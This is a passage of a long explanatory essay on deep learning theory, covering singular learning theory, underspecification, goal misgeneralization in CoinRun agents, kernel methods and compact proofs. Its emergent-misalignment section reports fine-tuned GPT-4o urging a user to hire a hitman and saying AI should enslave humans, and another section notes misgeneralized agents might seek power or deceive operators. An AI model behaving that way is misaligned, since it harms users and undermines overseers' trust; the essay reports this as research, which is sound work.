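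Skalse criticizes the theory on other grounds in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), but doesn't think the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling matters much, because the two behave quite similarly in experiments. Chiang and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn weights supports this view.

A commenter on Skalse's post disagreed, citing small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, which sometimes learn the general rule and sometimes memorize the examples. The commenter argued that nobody can explain the memorizing networks without treating gradient descent as very different from sampling from the posterior. Skalse replied that memorizing solutions also have some posterior probability, so they should turn up occasionally, and asked whether they turn up more often than that probability implies.

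Researchers could answer that question for small networks by training thousands of them and comparing how often each solution appears with its posterior probability. The missing jump to the hexagon suggests that the two would sometimes differ, at least when a barrier separates the solutions. In the discussion of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* in April 2026, an advocate of the theory expected the gap to turn out smaller than it looks now. The advocate thought that the posterior probabilities of different regions largely determine where gradient descent goes, but said that the work to show this still lay ahead.

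### Is the formula accurate with more weights than examples?

A critic in the same discussion raised a more technical objection. Watanabe's formula becomes accurate as n grows with the network held fixed, but large networks often have more weights than training examples, which the critic argued is the opposite situation. The critic guessed that networks usually start to generalize well before n is large enough for the loss and λ ln n to outweigh the terms the formula treats as small.

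The earlier example with two regions shows how much these terms can matter. Suppose the better-fitting region leaves each of 1,000 weights about 10 per cent less room than the simpler region does. This adds roughly 100 to its free energy, regardless of the number of examples, and moves the switch from about 42,600 examples to about 53,600. In a network with a billion weights, such differences could easily be larger than the terms kept in the formula.

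The advocate replied that calling this a theory of infinite data is misleading, because physicists constantly use approximations that become exact only in a limit. Only experiments, the advocate argued, can show when such approximations are good enough. The critic answered that theorists can also estimate the neglected terms or work out special cases. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* takes a middle position. It agrees that the formula holds once n is large enough, but recommends describing networks using quantities like the free energy itself, which make sense at any n.

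The polygon experiment partly supports the advocate, because the formula worked with only 600 examples. But the network had 18 parameters, so there were about 33 examples per parameter. The accurate estimates for large linear networks show that researchers can measure the coefficient when weights outnumber examples, but not that it determines which solution learning favors.

### Do the estimates measure the learning coefficient?

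The critic also doubted that the estimates are close to the true coefficient. λ is defined by how volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, but the estimator samples weights whose loss is higher than the trained network's by about λ ln n / n. With 50,000 examples and a coefficient of 1,000, this difference is about 0.2, which may be too large to show how volume shrinks near zero tolerance.

Lau and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the theory. The coefficient is defined using all the weights in a small ball around the solution, while the estimator uses a gentle pull towards the centre. They conjecture that both give the same coefficient if the pull has a suitable strength, but leave the proof to future work. In practice, they have to choose the size of the noisy steps separately for networks of different sizes. Steps that are too small give low estimates, and steps that are too large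 can make the calculation diverge. Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. Chen and colleagues got negative values for their most singular solutions, although the ranking of the solutions was still correct.

Researchers can therefore compare networks of the same design with reasonable confidence, but should be wary of the absolute values. The main check on accuracy at scale uses linear networks, which lack the nonlinear functions that make real networks useful.

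### Skalse's criticism

Skalse's main objection is that a Bayesian learner favors solutions with low learning coefficients, but the theory doesn't show that these solutions are simple functions of the kind that generalize. Whether they are depends on how weights map to functions, and Watanabe's general theorems apply to almost any such mapping. The objection would stand even if gradient descent were perfectly Bayesian and every estimate were exact.

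Skalse's example is a learning machine with 15 weights that fits polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argued that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than simpler functions that fit the same data. This appears to be a mistake. Each of the five terms contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, by the same algebra as for w₁²w₂², so every polynomial the machine can produce has a learning coefficient of 5/2.

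The objection survives, though, because Lau and colleagues constructed an example that works. Their machine has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₂ is correct, the error near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶, and the coefficient is 1/16. If f₁ is correct, the coefficient is 1/2. Suppose the squared difference between the two functions averages 1. Then 56 per cent of all settings reproduce the lookup table to within an error of 0.0001, and only about 0.1 per cent reproduce the simple function that closely. This machine is biased towards the lookup table.

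Lau and colleagues accept that a low coefficient means a function is easy for a particular network to represent, and that it would therefore be circular to cite a preference for low coefficients as the reason networks prefer simple functions. They suspect that real networks differ from their contrived machine, because the weights of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial that mixes two ready-made answers. Skalse agrees that low coefficients and simplicity almost certainly go together in neural networks, but argues that someone still has to explain why.

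Skalse credits Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on both the estimator and the polygon experiment, with putting the point most clearly. In the comments, Murfet separated two questions. One is how a model with far more parameters than examples can possibly generalize well, and he thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The average loss on fresh data of a network drawn from the posterior is about

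L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is a second geometric quantity, the singular fluctuation. The number of weights does not appear, so a huge network can generalize well if λ and ν are small. The other question is why they are small for neural networks trained on natural data. Murfet wrote that the theory is far from answering this, because nobody knows what sets neural networks apart from other singular models or what makes data "natural". He saw the theory's value in explaining phase transitions and the structures that emerge from them, and Skalse agreed that it might do well there.

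The advocate in the April 2026 discussion conceded the same thing. The theory shows that very large models need not generalize badly under Bayesian learning, which would have saved theorists years of confusion, but it does not explain why they generalize well.

Skalse prefers to study directly how weights map to functions. He argues that functions with short descriptions take up exponentially more of the weight space, and that gradient descent finds roughly what random sampling would. One commenter replied that this is very close to the idea behind the learning coefficient, since both measure volumes of weights. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, also saw Skalse's approach as part of learning theory for singular models. He suggested that Skalse's real complaint was that deep learning researchers want something the theory does not currently provide. That seems right,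 but Skalse's account has a similar gap, because he does not know exactly which kind of complexity neural networks avoid.

### Which obstacle matters most?

Singular learning theory is stuck partly because several proofs are missing. Theorists have exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks and a few other models, but not for deep nonlinear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm guaranteed to find the coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, which shows how far exact methods are from handling models with billions of weights. It also notes that the sampling behind the practical estimates has no convergence guarantee. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether one of the theory's technical conditions holds for real data.

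Other missing pieces are measurements that require no new mathematics. Researchers could check the estimator on small nonlinear networks whose coefficients they can calculate, count how often gradient descent reaches each solution, and publish predictions about language models before training them. The counts would do more than any available theorem to show whether the free energy formula applies to ordinary training.

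Neither kind of progress would be enough to predict what a large network learns. The free energy formula compares solutions, but someone has to supply them. Chen and colleagues could list the polygons, and *Patterning* dealt with two known algorithms for balancing parentheses. For a language model, nobody knows what the list would contain or how to divide the weight space into meaningful regions. The coefficient can't identify a solution by itself, since one variant of the pentagon has the same coefficient as the hexagon, 8.5, but represents the inputs differently. Susceptibilities give a finer description, but only of an already trained network. To predict what a new network will learn, theorists need a concept they don't yet have, one that would let them derive the candidate solutions from the data.

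## Is test error the wrong thing to predict?

In some small tasks, there are only a few solutions that training might find. One such task shows why test error can be useless for telling them apart.

Suppose a classifier has to tell photographs of boats from photographs of buses. In the training data, every boat is on water and every bus is on a road. The classifier receives two numbers for each photograph. The shape, r, is +1 for a boat and −1 for a bus. The background, s, is +1 for water and −1 for road. Because the background fills more of the picture, it enters at three times the strength, and the output is

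f = w₁r + w₂ × 3s

A positive output means "boat". Since r and s are always equal in the training data, every output is exactly right if w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. One solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, a rule that uses only shape. Another is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/3, a shortcut that uses only background. Both have zero test error, but for a boat on a trailer the rule gives "boat" and the shortcut gives "bus".

The same thing can happen in a network of any size. If two functions differ only on inputs that the source of the training data never produces, their test errors are equal, because those inputs contribute nothing to the average. A bound may give the two functions different limits, for instance because one can be stored in a smaller file, but both are limits on the same test error. Even a perfect theory of test error would not predict what the network does with the boat on the trailer.

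Training still determines the answer. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, every step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, so it ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The output for the boat on the trailer is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which means "bus". If the shape had entered at three times the strength instead, the answer would have been "boat". Training on more photographs of the same kind would not change these results.

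Exceptions in the training data would help, but slowly. If 2 per cent of the training photographs have the wrong background for their vehicle, only the rule fits every photograph. But the pattern of errors that separates the rule from the shortcut shrinks about 140 times more slowly than the other pattern. An engineer who stops training early gets a classifier that still relies on the background, even though its test error is only 2 per cent.

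### Same accuracy, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem in networks built for practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions with about the same test error. Accidents such as the random starting weights then decide which cue a network uses, so identically trained networks should have different faults. A more familiar failure occurs when a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training source. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a network that relies on the ink will score better on such photographs than one that ignores it. In that case, every well-trained network should have the same fault.

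They trained 50 copies of an image network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on another collection of photographs. They then tested all the copies on altered ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

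| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Still, nearly all the copies did badly on pixelated photographs. A theory that predicted only the fall in average accuracy, from 75.9 to 19.7 per cent, would capture most of what happened.

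The language models in the study differed more in ways that users would care about. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others with similar scores on the original task.

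None of the four programmes predicted these particular differences, but theorists could calculate that such differences should exist. D'Amour and colleagues, building on earlier work by Mei and Montanari, analyzed a very wide network whose hidden units keep their random starting weights. Two such networks with different random weights have the same test error in the limit, yet the functions they compute are nearly as different as that error allows. For either network, a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. However, finding the shift requires the network's own random weights, and the target in the calculation is a linear function. The result doesn't help predict which photographs or sentences will expose a difference.

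### The agent that ran past the coin

In other cases, every training run goes wrong in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents, which are networks that choose actions in an environment and learn from rewards. They define goal misgeneralization as an agent keeping its skills in a new environment but using them for something other than what its training rewarded.

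Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. In most of its successes, the agent could therefore have come across the coin by chance on its route. A researcher who looked only at the 59 per cent might have concluded that the agent was seeking the coin.

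Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The outcome is harder to guess when the choice is between two visible cues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color instead of shape.

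An agent can also learn a misleading goal that matches the reward only imperfectly. In another maze task, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

Researchers foresaw this kind of failure, but by informal argument. Langosco and colleagues based one of their mazes on a suggestion Hubinger made in 2020, and the keys and chests on one Barnett made in 2019. They argue that failures should be common because most complex tasks contain such proxies, and that the inductive bias of the network and the training method mostly determines which proxy an agent learns.

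The four programmes are poorly suited to predicting that choice. Generalization bounds apply only to more levels of the same kind as those in training. The standard kernel and mean-field results assume a fixed source of data, but an agent's actions affect what it sees. Singular learning theory at least suggests a calculation. If two solutions fit the training data equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 2, a Bayesian learner with 100,000 independent examples should favor the simpler one, with the lower coefficient, by about 10 billion to one, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula. If the shortcut is the simpler one, more data of the same kind will only strengthen that preference. But someone would still have to identify the two solutions, estimate their coefficients and show that the formula applies to agents trained by reward.

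### Narrow training with broad effects

Few people predicted the next result, even informally. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model learned the task and wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of held-out requests. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and told another that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50 per cent.

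Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before the first publication showed it was highly unexpected.

In control experiments, secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. What the model learned therefore depended on the request as well as the code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the intent the answers imply. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models only on number sequences produced by a model instructed to be evil. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666, appeared often in these sequences. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had a format similar to the training data.

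Stopping training early does not look like a remedy, because the model's skill at the narrow task and its misalignment were still growing together late in training. The effect also does not depend on the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, since Betley and colleagues found it in a raw model too.

Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion weights. They also produced it by training a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of weights. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the adapter has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

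Some results are less robust than they first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect was an artifact of differences in answer length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Like earlier researchers, they could produce misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but they consider it much more brittle than the earlier work implied.

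A single misalignment rate shares some of test error's weaknesses. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in very different ways. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences might come from the random seed, as they did with BERT. Control models trained on the same requests with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so the requests themselves did not cause it.

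Domingues and colleagues say the cause is still disputed. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona already in the model. Others emphasize the intent or context that the data imply, or properties of the training process. The explanations are based on different models and data, so they are hard to test against each other.

### Could kernel theory have predicted it?

The neural tangent kernel programme offers the most plausible route to a prediction, because fine-tuning may change the weights so little that the linear approximation holds. Suppose the 6,000 examples each have a similarity of 1 with themselves and 0.01 with one another, and that training moves the output on each by 1. A question with a similarity of only 0.005 to each example then moves by

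6,000 × 0.005 / (1 + 5,999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.49

Thousands of tiny similarities can add up to half the full effect if their effects are all in the same direction. A theorist could use the original model's kernel to compute these effects before any fine-tuning and see which answers to unrelated questions would shift.

Some recent measurements fit this picture. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the changes fine-tuning made to a model's internal activity on training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They could also use the model's activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This method predicts learned behaviour in advance, but it relies on measuring a model that has already been trained. A predictor of this kind also has to learn from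 fine-tuned models with known misalignment scores.

The kernel calculation also has to start from a trained model. Theorists would have needed a reason to compute the similarity between insecure code and marital advice, and the theory provided none.

### What would a better target be?

Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal that its training rewarded. The CoinRun agent is a harmless example of failure, but Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. An advanced system with the wrong goal might seek power or deceive its operators. Emergent misalignment differs because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and, as Betley and colleagues describe it, not directed at any goal. In both cases, good performance on the training task is weak evidence of how the system will behave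 elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues describe how an observer could infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. The observer starts with a probability for each possible goal R and updates it after watching a sequence of moves τ:

probability of R given τ ∝ (probability of τ given R) × (initial probability of R)

On the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves. An observer who initially thinks the goal is four times as likely to be reaching the coin as going right will still think so after 100,000 levels. A single level with the coin in the middle could reverse the odds.

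Keeping test error as the measure and adding unusual cases to the test set, such as boats on trailers and displaced coins, is sound when someone has thought of those cases. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests of this kind, and the experiments with randomly placed coins show that a few unusual examples in training can change what an agent learns. But unusual cases can be hard to anticipate. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have thought to test a model fine-tuned on code by telling it they were bored. There can also be a great many of them. If 20 yes-or-no cues always agree in the training data, only two of their more than a million possible combinations occur there.

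A theory that covers cases nobody thought of has to predict which function training selects from those that fit the data well. When runs differ by chance, as they did with BERT, the theory should give the probability of each outcome. Simon and colleagues ask whether networks minimize some precisely defined measure of complexity among functions with low loss. If they do, theorists could compare the complexity of the rule with that of the shortcut.

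The theory also has to describe the selected function in terms relevant to the model's behavior. The weights 0.1 and 0.3 are informative only because we know the second belongs to the background. An exact prediction of a language model's billions of weights would only give us the trained model, which engineers already have. A rougher statement would be more useful, for example that the classifier relies on the background or that the fine-tuned model will give malicious advice outside programming.

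The complaint that theorists chose the wrong target fits generalization bounds best. Theorists in the other three programmes were already trying to predict more than test error, and the kernel formula would even give an answer for the boat on the trailer. But they succeeded only for simplified networks or for tasks whose structure they knew in advance, so a better target would not have been enough.

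### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues reply to a similar complaint, that theories of training are too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary. Learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, but it could help researchers who study mechanisms inside networks to define features precisely and explain why those mechanisms form during training. They compare this possible role to that of evolution, which explains the structures that biologists find.

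They also argue that partial theories are useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Besides the rules for choosing learning rates, they cite kernel-based methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. An engineer might use these methods to find the examples that made a model more likely to give malicious answers.

Test error may also be a better guide to unfamiliar inputs than the boat example suggests. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* describes a pattern called accuracy on the line. Among image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, those that do better on its test photographs also tend to do better on a related collection, CINIC-10. The post explains this by supposing that classifiers differ in skill and photographs in difficulty. The pattern is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' findings, because it appears across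 classifiers of very different accuracy, while their copies of each network were almost equally accurate. However, both collections contain ordinary photographs of the same ten classes, so the pattern may not extend to inputs on which a rule and a shortcut give different answers.

### If networks converge

Prediction would be easier if networks trained differently ended up alike, because researchers could study one and apply the results to others. Simon and colleagues collect evidence that this happens. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. The post on deep learning and statistics describes an experiment that joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels, with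 little loss of performance.

But Simon and colleagues caution that the degree of convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. They list finding the right measure among the field's open problems.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behavior. In the boat example, the rule and the shortcut use the same representation, r and 3s, and differ only in how they weight it. Two large networks might likewise represent the same properties of a photograph but rely on them to different degrees.

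When behaviour does converge, it becomes easier to predict but not necessarily better. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization across several random seeds, so one CoinRun agent's behaviour was a good predictor of another's, but they still had to train the first agent. A theory that explained the convergence could make that training unnecessary, perhaps by deriving the shared representation from the data.

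### Would a theory of averages be enough?

*Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about Simon and colleagues' paper, objects that learning mechanics has the wrong goal because it describes averages over a whole network and cannot recover the algorithms that a particular network has learned, let alone help anyone audit that network. The reviewer concludes that even if learning mechanics fully succeeded, it would not be a scientific theory of deep learning. The reviewer adds that simple toy models of how networks store features have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses methods derived from them.

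This is a fair objection to learning mechanics as a complete theory, but Simon and colleagues don't claim that it would be one. For learned behaviour, the important question is whether the lower level can provide what the higher levels need. A commenter on the review explained why this is difficult. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how anyone could work that out in a principled way from only the loss functions for the three tasks. The commenter concluded that theorists should concentrate on the structure of data. The reviewer replied that generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

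Emergent misalignment supports both. Models trained on insecure code also gave bad advice, presumably because of patterns in the text they had learned from earlier. But Betley and colleagues found that the effect was nearly absent in weaker models, so the data alone do not determine it. A kernel can measure how closely two tasks are related for a particular trained model, but a prediction before training would require deriving that relationship from the text and the training method, which nobody can yet do.

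## Would easier proofs have changed the outcome?

Everything a network learns follows mathematically from things its engineers already know. On this view, the derivation was too hard for anyone to foresee that training on insecure code would produce bad marital advice, but better mathematicians or faster theorem provers might have predicted it.

The history of the field gives this argument some support. Simon and colleagues say the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the training equations are nonlinear, high-dimensional and coupled (the change in each weight depends on the other weights). Theorists have found exact solutions mostly by simplifying the network until the equations separate, and specialists have then spent years adding the complications back one at a time.

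A training run is already a complete step-by-step derivation of the final weights. Theorists want a much shorter derivation that ends in a statement about features or behaviour. They have found one for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions.

### What an exact solution delivers

With one hidden layer, a deep linear network computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Multiplying the two tables gives a single table, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. Training is still complicated, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the training equations exactly for certain starting weights.

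They tested the solution on 32 artificial items, each with 1,000 properties generated from a family tree. A real tree might first divide living things into animals and plants, then animals into birds and fish, and eventually birds into canaries and robins. The correlations between items and properties break up into modes, each pairing a pattern of items with a pattern of properties. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger for broad distinctions than for fine ones.

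Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights give each mode its own route through the hidden layer. If u is the strength with which the network currently represents a mode, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

with time in units set by the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. Suppose two modes have strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The network has half learned the stronger mode at time 1.04 and the weaker one at time 3.45. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one is still below 1 per cent of its final strength. The network therefore learns the modes one after another, largest first, and its loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

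Without the hidden layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and the network would have half learned both modes at time 0.69. Depth makes the network learn the modes in sequence, even though it doesn't change what the network can compute. An engineer who stops training early gets a network that has learned the broad distinctions and almost none of the fine ones. Theorists can calculate this inductive bias in advance from the data and the training rule.

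The solution also led to practical advice: choose starting weights that rotate each layer's input without stretching it. Deeper linear networks took more steps to train with ordinary random starting weights, but with the recommended weights, the number of steps on MNIST stopped growing with depth, in networks of up to 100 layers. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, describes an exact solution for training and test error, at any depth and for data with any structure, as a "gold standard" of understanding.

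### Where the solution fails

Saxe and colleagues also trained networks with a smooth nonlinear function on the family-tree task and got similar learning curves. They warned that the similarity probably depends on the task, and that their solutions should become inaccurate once the weights grow large enough for the nonlinearity to matter.

The change of coordinates that separates the modes is the step that fails. In a linear network, a theorist can rotate the hidden layer's activity and undo the rotation in the next layer without affecting the output. Suppose two hidden units carry the values 1 and −1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives √2 and 0, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. If the units replace negative values with zero, the original pair becomes 1 and 0. The rotated pair has no negative values, so it stays the same and rotates back to 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Because the rotations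 no longer cancel, the modes interfere with each other and the equations don't separate.

The data also become harder to summarize. Under Saxe and colleagues' assumptions, a table of correlations between inputs and outputs contains everything about the data that affects training. This isn't true for a nonlinear network. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. The label's correlation with either input is zero, as it would be if the label were a coin flip. A linear network can't learn anything about the product or the coin flip, but a nonlinear one can learn the product.

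Progress since 2013 has been slow. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) covered networks of any depth and width and allowed for randomness, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) was still deriving exact learning dynamics for linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyzed networks that replace negative totals with zero as combinations of linear modules. Such a network is linear for any group of inputs that switch on the same units, but the theorist has to know which inputs those are.

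Faster proofs would have shortened the 11 years between the first of these solutions and *From Lazy to Rich*. They would have helped less with nonlinear networks, because theorists would first have needed a replacement for the modes. Describing the data and the network in terms of modes made a short solution possible, and nobody has found an equally good description for nonlinear networks in general.

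### Calculations that came before proofs

Researchers have found many useful results without a proof. For example, engineers often want to process more examples at each training step so they can spread the work over more computers, and they need to know how to adjust the learning rate. Suppose they take k steps with learning rate η and batches of B examples. If the gradient hardly changes over those steps, the weights move by kη times the gradient, plus random noise with variance proportional to kη²/B. Doubling both η and B and halving k leaves both quantities the same, so training should follow nearly the same path.

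This is the linear scaling rule, and it works well enough that engineers use it when they change the batch size. The calculation doesn't show how long the gradient stays nearly constant in a real network. Simon and colleagues also cite a 2022 argument by Malladi and co-workers that, for adaptive optimizers, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

The rule for the size of starting weights is even older. Simon and colleagues trace it to 1998 work by LeCun and co-workers and note that it follows easily from the central limit theorem, which describes sums of many independent terms. Theorems about training very wide networks came two decades later.

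These examples weaken the case that proofs are the bottleneck. But like the rules for widening a network, they don't depend on what the network is learning. When studying features, theorists have been short of both reliable heuristic calculations and proofs.

### Did theorists have too many proofs?

Simon and colleagues tell newcomers that the conference system tends to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. If they are right, this may be why theorists wrote so many long proofs even though short calculations are useful, and they may have produced more proofs than the field could use.

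Fourteen researchers who know the system well say this, but they give no data to support it, and they prefer simple theories themselves. They also describe a different pressure, to add an engineering benefit to a scientific paper so that it looks relevant. A comparison of reviewers' scores for papers that reach similar results by long and short arguments would be stronger evidence.

Many generalization bounds were not reliably close to the true error, which is consistent with the complaint, but theorists would have produced the same record if they had simply proved what they could. Some theorems also need difficult proofs, including the one behind the limit of deep, feature-learning networks. The field could easily have had too many proofs about worst-case error and too few about training.

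### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Proofs can also test whether someone understands a trained network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Such a proof requires no understanding, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. Researchers who know how the network works should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less computation.

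They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in the random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single layer consisting only of attention. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. Inspecting the weights showed that raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so a number larger than another by 5 received nearly 500 times as much. The network then copied the number it attended to most.

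Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each combines a general mathematical argument with a calculation on the network's weights that gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Four of the strategies show the range:

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
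|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Similar, with a cruder limit on approximation errors | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second strategy works because if a network of this kind is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. This strategy cuts the computation by a factor of about 4 million and loses less than 5 percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. In general, proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter. Among proofs that simplified the attention pattern in the same way, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that the simplification described more accurately. Proof length and guaranteed accuracy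 together therefore give a rough measure of how good an explanation is. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the networks.

The short proofs lose accuracy because small errors add up. They save computation by replacing each table of weights with its main pattern and setting an upper limit on what is left over. Suppose there are 10,000 leftover terms, each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1. A worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show that the signs are mixed, and checking them one by one would take the computation that the proof was meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables that the network multiplies together, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

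They suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If there is no short proof either, no automated prover can find one, however fast it is. The theorem would be true and the network would work, but only a long calculation could confirm the theorem.

Gross and colleagues repeated the experiment on 604 more networks with different input lengths, but these had the same simple design. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025 and recommends compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism. Extending the method to language models would require handling many layers and components that the original networks lacked. It would also require a formal definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers but very hard when the task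 is giving advice that isn't malicious.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that accumulating errors might become manageable if researchers settled for guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has pursued this idea for several years. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general method for estimating quantities by reasoning when a proof is infeasible. A heuristic argument of this kind treats quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them. It would estimate the total of the 10,000 leftover terms at about 1, and would revise that estimate if someone noticed that most of the signs were positive.

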